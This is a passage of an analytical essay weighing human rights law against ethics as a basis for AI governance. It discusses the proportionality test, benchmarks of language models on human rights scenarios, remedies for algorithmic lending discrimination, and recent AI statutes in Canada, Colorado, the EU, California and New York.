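The philosopher Cansu Canca (2019) made a broader complaint about the 2018 report in *AI & Global Governance*. She argues that people agree about human rights only in general terms, and that in general terms they agree about ethics too. Almost everyone values health, privacy and justice. The difficulty starts when these values conflict, and the Universal Declaration does not explain how to trade one off against another.

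Her example is the report's own case study of medical diagnosis. Raso and colleagues cite an AI system that correctly detected cancerous skin lesions 72% of the time, compared with 66% for dermatologists. They expect such tools to advance the rights to health, life, work and education. But developers need large amounts of health and genetic data to train the tools, and patients cannot change their genes if the data leaks. An insurer might use the data to refuse cover, or the police might use it to trace a suspect.

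Canca says that human rights, utilitarianism and Kantian ethics all recommend the same thing if engineers can fully protect privacy and still build a good tool. She is interested in cases where they cannot and patients are dying in the meantime. A utilitarian would look for the policy that does the least harm overall. A Kantian would ask what privacy requires when only sophisticated methods could link the data to a person. Theorists of social justice would ask which parts of society gain and lose. In her view, the Declaration leads to a "dead end", and people then have to fall back on national laws that interpret rights differently.

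Canca is right that the report lists the benefits and the threat to privacy without establishing whether the benefits justify the threat. She is less fair when she says its authors propose to replace ethics, because they did not propose that.

She also does too little to show that ethics fares better. Her three approaches could easily give three different answers, and she offers no way to choose among them, though she thinks ethical reasoning can at least narrow the options to a set of justifiable ones. Article 29 of the Declaration also partly addresses conflicts, by allowing the law to limit rights to secure the rights of others, or for public order and the general welfare. But it gives no procedure for deciding when a limit goes too far, so her main point stands if the Declaration is the only human rights law considered.

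### The proportionality test

Human rights law includes the Covenants and case law. Jones calls the objection that human rights offer no guidance when values conflict "largely unfounded", because courts and UN bodies have spent decades weighing rights against one another. For instance, the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions on peaceful assembly only if they conform with the law and are necessary for purposes such as public safety or protecting other people's rights.

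Lawyers call the general method the proportionality test. A limit on a right must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, be necessary for that aim, and bring a benefit that justifies the harm to the right.

Canca's case needs some detail before anyone can apply the test. Suppose a public health service wants to train a tool to detect cancer on the records of a million patients without asking each of them for consent. Waiting for consent would delay the tool by two years, during which the service expects doctors to miss 300 cancers the tool would have found.

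1. Using the records for a new purpose interferes with privacy, so the service needs consent or another basis in law. If no law allows the plan, it fails here, however many cancers the tool would find. The transfer of British health records to Google DeepMind would have failed at this step.
2. The aim must be legitimate. Protecting health is an accepted reason for limiting privacy, so the plan passes.
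3. The service must show that less intrusive means would not do. It might remove names, use fewer records, recruit volunteers or train the tool without letting the data leave its hospitals. If an equally good tool is possible that way, the service has to build it that way. Canca's technical solution belongs at this step, as a legal requirement.
4. Suppose the service has taken every such precaution and a small risk remains that someone could identify patients. It must now show that finding 300 cancers earlier justifies that risk to a million people.

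Canca overlooks how much the first three steps can settle. They can rule out a plan, and they require the service to produce evidence about alternatives.

The fourth step still needs a moral judgement. Judges can consider how sensitive the data is, how good the safeguards are and whether patients may opt out. But no treaty fixes how many missed cancers outweigh one exposed medical record. A judge who thinks that nobody may use a patient's records without her consent will set different limits on their use from a judge who adds up the expected harm. Canca described much the same disagreement between Kantians and utilitarians.

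The answer may also differ between countries. Jones explains that human rights law leaves governments some discretion over how they implement many rights, which European lawyers call the "margin of appreciation". Governments have no discretion over torture or slavery, and the amount varies for other rights. Two governments could therefore decide the cancer case differently and both comply with the law, so Canca is partly right about national interpretations. The law still limits those interpretations. In 2021, for example, the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain's former system for intercepting communications in bulk lacked the safeguards that the right to privacy requires.

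### Rights as a starting point

Some AI researchers who favour human rights claim less for them than Jones does. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) treat rights as a baseline that has support in many cultures and that people can build on for particular settings. They accept that the language of rights may not express every concern, including some about collective goods and the distribution of wealth. They consider respect for human rights "necessary but not sufficient" for ethical AI.

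Their account of the right to health also bears on Canca's case. The right is to the "highest attainable standard" of health, so a state's obligations depend on what it can provide. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that if AI makes good diagnosis cheap, the right may come to include access to AI services. The patients waiting for the cancer tool would then have a stronger claim than Canca's description implies, though it would still compete with privacy.

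The two camps are closer on this question than their titles suggest. Jones also calls human rights necessary but not sufficient, and Canca considers the Declaration a good tool for spotting what might be wrong with a system.

Researchers have recently begun to use the Declaration to test AI models. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models 144 scenarios, in eight languages, in which a government restricts a right. They scored each answer from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). The models endorsed limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political rights. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

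Instructions mattered even more. The average English score differed by 3.10 points, out of a possible 4, depending on whether Samway and colleagues told the models to defend individual rights or government authority. Claude Sonnet 4's score changed least. Newer models have since replaced many of those in the study, but the results still give good reason to doubt any claim that a model respects the Declaration if the evidence comes from one language and one set of instructions.

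Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question of hard cases in *UDHRBench*. They put 1,124 questions about the Declaration to four chatbots, and two of the researchers judged whether each answer was consistent with it. On questions meant to put rights under pressure, 73% of ChatGPT's answers were consistent, compared with 45% of Grok's. The researchers then had AI models judge the answers, and most of these models agreed well with the human judgments on clear cases.

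The judges disagreed on the 711 borderline answers, which upheld a right in some respects and undermined it in others. When both were given the same instructions and forced to choose, the ChatGPT judge classified 62% of these answers as conflicting with the Declaration, while Fanar, a Qatari model, classified 91% as consistent with it. This supports Canca's narrower claim that the Declaration's text leaves hard cases open. It does not test the wider law, because the instructions mentioned only general principles and did not take the judges through a proportionality analysis.

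Some of the human labels are also debatable. One question was whether the authorities may detain a person who has made credible death threats but has not been violent. Raad and colleagues marked support for detention as a violation because they read Article 9 of the Declaration as prohibiting detention for anticipated conduct. But Article 9 prohibits "arbitrary" detention, and a court would have to decide whether a particular detention is arbitrary. On the researchers' reading, New York's judges could not hold anyone before trial for being likely to miss a hearing, whether or not they used an algorithm.

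## Remedies, speed and the laws made since

A court can weigh one right against another only if somebody brings a case. Near the end of their 2018 report, Raso and colleagues explain why many people harmed by AI will never bring one, and why the due diligence the report recommends cannot prevent all of the harm.

Small, young companies often do not know they have a responsibility to carry out due diligence. The authors think this matters more in AI than elsewhere because AI products can spread so quickly. Developers may also be too far from the people affected to judge the effects, since some systems are "empty vessels" that customers fill with their own training data. The authors mention the June 2018 controversy over Microsoft's facial recognition and the US policy of separating migrant children from their parents, and speculate that Microsoft could not have foreseen such a use when it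 signed the contract.

Even a careful developer will struggle to predict what a system will do once it is running, and with machine learning she may not understand its output afterwards either. The authors argue that due diligence must therefore never be "once and done", and that computer scientists may have to invent new ways to measure harm to rights. This is sensible advice, but it will be hardest to follow for small firms, which know the least about the subject.

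Remedies are the third difficulty. Krishnamurthy and his co-authors expect courts to do best in criminal justice, where the law sets out defendants' procedural rights in detail, though they note the heavy criticism of the US Supreme Court for declining to review *Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Companies have also set up their own complaint schemes, through which mining companies have compensated victims of sexual violence and technology companies handle requests from people who want to be "forgotten" online. Such schemes work for a few people with serious, identifiable injuries, but the co-authors concede that the schemes were never meant for small, hidden harms to many people.

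### Seven refusals and three offers

The authors give the example of a loan applicant whom seven lenders refuse and three accept. Some of the seven discriminated against her. The authors ask whether she would even suspect it, what she would have to prove and whether a claim would be worth the money.

A woman turned down by seven of ten lenders probably would not suspect discrimination, because she cannot see how they treated other applicants. The three approvals also make the seven refusals look like ordinary caution.

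Proof is even harder. Suppose one of the seven lenders approves 60 of every 100 white applicants with her income and credit history, but only 50 of every 100 Black applicants. If she is Black, she needs the lender's records to discover the gap, and the lender may call its model a trade secret. Even if she gets the records, the lender would still have refused 40 of those 50 rejected Black applicants at the white approval rate, so on these figures there is only a one in five chance that the disparity is why she was refused.

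A lawsuit could also cost her more than she lost. Suppose a lender's discrimination means she borrows $10,000 for three years at 9% instead of 8%. She pays about $167 more over the life of the loan, which an expert witness could easily charge for an hour's work. Ten thousand such borrowers would lose $1.67 million in total, enough to justify a lawsuit, but each of them has the same reasons not to start one.

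A legislature can make it more worthwhile to seek a remedy. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give reasons for a refusal, and an applicant who wins in court can recover her legal fees and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires countries to provide an effective remedy but leaves such details to them.

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, names these obstacles. She calls the difficulty of noticing and proving harm the "knowledge gap problem". The "threshold problem" is that the loss is too small to be worth challenging. She adds an "egocentrism problem", in which people consent to a practice for their own benefit and thereby weaken everyone's protection. For example, an applicant in a hurry for a loan will agree to almost any use of her data.

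Smuha argues more broadly that some harms are to society rather than to any one person. People who never apply for a loan still have an interest in living in a society that does not discriminate by race, but a law that relies on injured individuals to bring complaints gives them no standing. Drawing on European environmental law, she proposes mandatory impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring, and a right to go to court without proof of personal injury. These would help with the seven lenders, because a regulator holding the records of all ten could find the gap in approval rates without waiting for the applicant to suspect it.

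### Jobs, winners and losers

The report also acknowledges that human rights law gives companies little guidance on unemployment. It attributes this partly to the human rights community, which gave priority to civil and political rights for 70 years, and partly to the law itself, since it is hard to tell when anyone has violated rights that states need only realise gradually.

They go further in their conclusion, writing that the institutions of democratic government are "the only ones with the legitimacy" to decide what distribution of benefits and burdens is fair. This is a large concession, because if AI affects most people mainly through their jobs, the central decision belongs to legislatures, and human rights law only sets limits on that decision.

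### Enforcement and its imitations

Anna Su, a law professor at the University of Toronto, doubts that human rights law is well enforced in any field. In *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (2022), she writes that international enforcement is "nonexistent" beyond the power to stigmatise, though regional systems such as Europe's may do better. National courts can act, as when one stopped Arkansas from using an algorithm that had cut home care so sharply that severely disabled people went for hours without food or a toilet. But this only helps people in countries with effective courts. Su sees no clear remedy, beyond mobilising public opinion, for the Uighurs whom the Chinese authorities watch with facial recognition in Xinjiang.

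She also fears co-optation, in which companies adopt the language and procedures of human rights and end up regulating themselves. Her example from outside technology is Nevsun, a Canadian mining company with a human rights policy based on the Guiding Principles. In 2015 an outside auditor judged the risk of child labour at its Eritrean mine "remote". In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada allowed Eritrean workers who alleged torture to sue the company in Canada.

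The example is a little loose, because child labour and torture are different abuses and the judges did not decide whether the allegations were true. The case also supports the opposing argument, because the workers relied directly on customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, and the court refused to rule out such a claim against a company. That is about as close as human rights law has come to binding a business without a statute. But the workers alleged slavery, forced labour and torture, and a biased credit score would probably not qualify.

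Su's worry about audits is more damaging to the 2018 report, since due diligence is its main recommendation for companies. One of her cases is Facebook's assessment in Myanmar, which left out the news feed algorithm. Even a competent assessment can become what she calls a "justificatory digital trail", a file the company shows when somebody complains. She thinks human rights law reduced to such paperwork is arguably as weak as a company's own code of ethics.

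Su still defends human rights law, with "tempered expectations". She argues that corporate codes are vague and written with little outside consultation, whereas human rights bodies give people in poorer countries somewhere to be heard. She also rejects the idea that rights protect only isolated individuals, citing a Canadian ruling that Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, had put the population under mass surveillance. But the regulators in that case were applying Canadian privacy statutes, so the ruling is better evidence for what Su elsewhere calls a domestic legal regime "informed by" human rights law than for the international law itself.

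Smuha, who is more sympathetic to the human rights approach, reaches a similar position. In an earlier paper, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), she answered the complaints that human rights are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract. She argued, for instance, that abstraction lets courts apply old rights to new machines. Yet she concluded that human rights only give AI governance a direction. Legislators still have to write concrete rules, and lawyers and engineers have to learn enough about each other's work to apply them.

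The most recent and most disappointed of these assessments is Shany's (2025) *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, a white paper for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Hopes that international human rights bodies would find ways to hold technology companies accountable, he writes, "remain largely unmet". Some major AI companies have only very general human rights policies, which do not explain which norms apply to which products, and such companies tend not to offer an independent complaints procedure. He also finds the usual method of enforcement, in which a victim brings a claim, largely ineffective against harms that are dispersed and hard to see, which was the loan applicant's difficulty seven years earlier.

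Shany wants to keep human rights law and add to it an international AI bill of human rights, which would include a new right to a human decision. The experts he consulted broadly agreed that a global treaty was unlikely, so he recommends starting with a non-binding text.

### The objection from slowness

Shany's precedents suggest that this route can lead to binding law, but slowly. The Covenants that grew out of the Universal Declaration came into force 28 years after it. The 2011 Guiding Principles influenced an EU directive on corporate due diligence, which the EU adopted in 2024 and has since postponed. Efforts to turn the Principles into a treaty have so far been "futile".

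In the 2018 report, Krishnamurthy and his co-authors also used their comparison with factories and cars, whose laws came decades late, to answer the charge of slowness. With the Guiding Principles already in place, they thought governments and engineers could design the controls on AI "concurrently with the technology itself". They expected some controls to be too permissive and others to block useful inventions.

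Legislators have acted quickly on AI by the standard of cars, which had no systematic safety studies until the 1940s. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, six years after the report.

That comparison is too generous, because AI was already in use and kept developing while legislators drafted laws. COMPAS, one of the report's own examples, dates from the late 1990s, and courts had been using it for years before 2018. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and Canada's government introduced its AI bill in June 2022, both before ChatGPT's public release in November 2022. Legislators then had to adapt drafts written for other systems to cover chatbots.

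It is also hard to credit the Guiding Principles with much of this. Su observes that many corporations have adopted due diligence procedures because of them, mostly by choice, but Shany's complaint about vague policies suggests that this has had limited effect. American loan applicants were already protected by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is 37 years older than the Principles. Ethics principles appeared sooner than the new AI laws, but a loan applicant cannot enforce them.

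### Krishnamurthy's work on legislation

Krishnamurthy's career since 2020 suggests that he, too, considers national legislation necessary. In March 2020 he submitted comments to Canada's Privacy Commissioner on behalf of 25 privacy researchers, according to his CV. The comments responded to the *Consultation on the OPC’s Proposals for ensuring appropriate regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020), which concerned a domestic statute, the federal privacy law for business. The Commissioner's office thought the statute fell short when applied to AI. According to Digital Watch's *Canadian data protection authority issues proposals for regulating AI*, the office later recommended reforms that would allow new uses of personal data for responsible innovation while upholding privacy as a fundamental right.

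The government's eventual answer was Bill C-27, which combined a new privacy law with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Liauw and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Planned Obsolescence*, thought the AI part would be out of date from its first day. They made three recommendations:

- **Cover the government.** The bill applied only to private companies. An existing directive on automated decisions had not stopped the federal police from using Clearview AI in violation of the Privacy Act.
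- **Define the main term.** Most of the duties applied to "high-impact" systems, but the bill left the meaning of that phrase to later regulations. It defined nine terms, against 44 in the EU's proposal.
- **Appoint an independent regulator.** The bill's commissioner would have assisted the minister for industry, whose department also promotes investment in the companies concerned.

They argue mainly by comparison with the EU's bill. They write often of "the rights of Canadians", and they wanted the definition of a high-impact system to depend on its effect on those rights, but the standards they cite are mostly statutes, draft laws and OECD guidance on regulators. Human rights law's influence is clearest in the first recommendation. That law primarily binds governments, so a human rights lawyer would naturally object to a bill that exempted them.

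On 26 October 2023 Krishnamurthy testified on the bill before a House of Commons committee. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member, asked him what the repercussions would be if Parliament did not go ahead with updated legislation (openparliament.ca, 2023). The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025 (Attard-Frost, 2025, *The Death of Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*). Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, attribute the delay that led to its failure to a series of missed opportunities, and note that its drafters had tied it closely to economic development.

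By then he had moved to Colorado, where Governor Jared Polis appointed him to the state's AI task force for 2024 and 2025. Polis had signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. It comes closer to the loan example than any other law in Krishnamurthy's later work. As signed, the Act required a lender that relied on AI to take reasonable care against discrimination, unless it was a bank already under equivalent supervision. The lender had to give a rejected applicant its reasons and let her correct wrong data and appeal, to a human where feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act, so the applicant could not sue under it.

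Colorado's legislators drew on discrimination and consumer protection law when they wrote the Act, which does not depend on any treaty. By May 2025 Colorado Public Radio was reporting a "standoff" over whether to revise, delay or implement it. That August the legislature moved the Act's starting date from February to June 2026.

In March 2025 Krishnamurthy's clinic filed a brief supporting the plaintiff in *Garcia v. Character AI*. Megan Garcia had sued the chatbot company in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. She alleged negligence, defective design and deceptive trade practices, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle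 in January 2026. A human rights lawyer could describe the case in terms of the right to life, but Garcia needed a claim she could bring against a company, and she had one under Florida law.

Krishnamurthy continued to invoke human rights in these years. In 2021 he and Yuan Stevens sent the Canadian government a submission on harmful online content subtitled "A Human Rights Approach", and he has since served on two government panels on the same subject. But in *Planned Obsolescence* he asks legislators for definitions, coverage and an independent regulator, all of which a supporter of AI ethics could ask for without citing a treaty.

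### What the new laws are based on

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the clearest attempt to put human rights into binding AI law. States that join it must keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members. It was not yet in force when Shany wrote in November 2025.

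The convention gives states wide discretion. Many of its articles require a state to "adopt or maintain measures" for some general purpose, such as accountability or equality, but let it choose which ones. The drafters considered adding a detailed list of rights, but people involved in the negotiations told Shany that agreement on one had not been politically feasible. A state may either apply the convention's obligations to private companies or address the risks in some other suitable way, so a company's duties still depend on national law. States may also exempt activities that protect national security. Access Now, a leading advocate of the rights approach, complains that the exemptions in this treaty and the EU's AI Act "make a mockery" of claims to rights-based governance.

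The EU's Act is more specific but less clearly a human rights law. Shany describes it as largely technical requirements that resemble consumer protection. This is a little too strong, because Article 27 of the Act as adopted requires a lender to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses a high-risk system to judge people's creditworthiness. This legal duty is close to the due diligence that Raso and colleagues wanted, though the assessment could still become the paperwork that Su describes.

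The newest American statutes have a different purpose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

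These laws give companies firm duties, and legislators wrote them to prevent disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Ten thousand borrowers losing $167 each would fall far below that threshold, and the laws do not help the loan applicant. They overlap with human rights law, since a disaster would violate the right to life, but legislators did not need the Covenants to write them.

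States and companies have also continued to make voluntary promises. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. They also promised outside testing "where appropriate", so a company can justify skipping a test by saying it was not appropriate.
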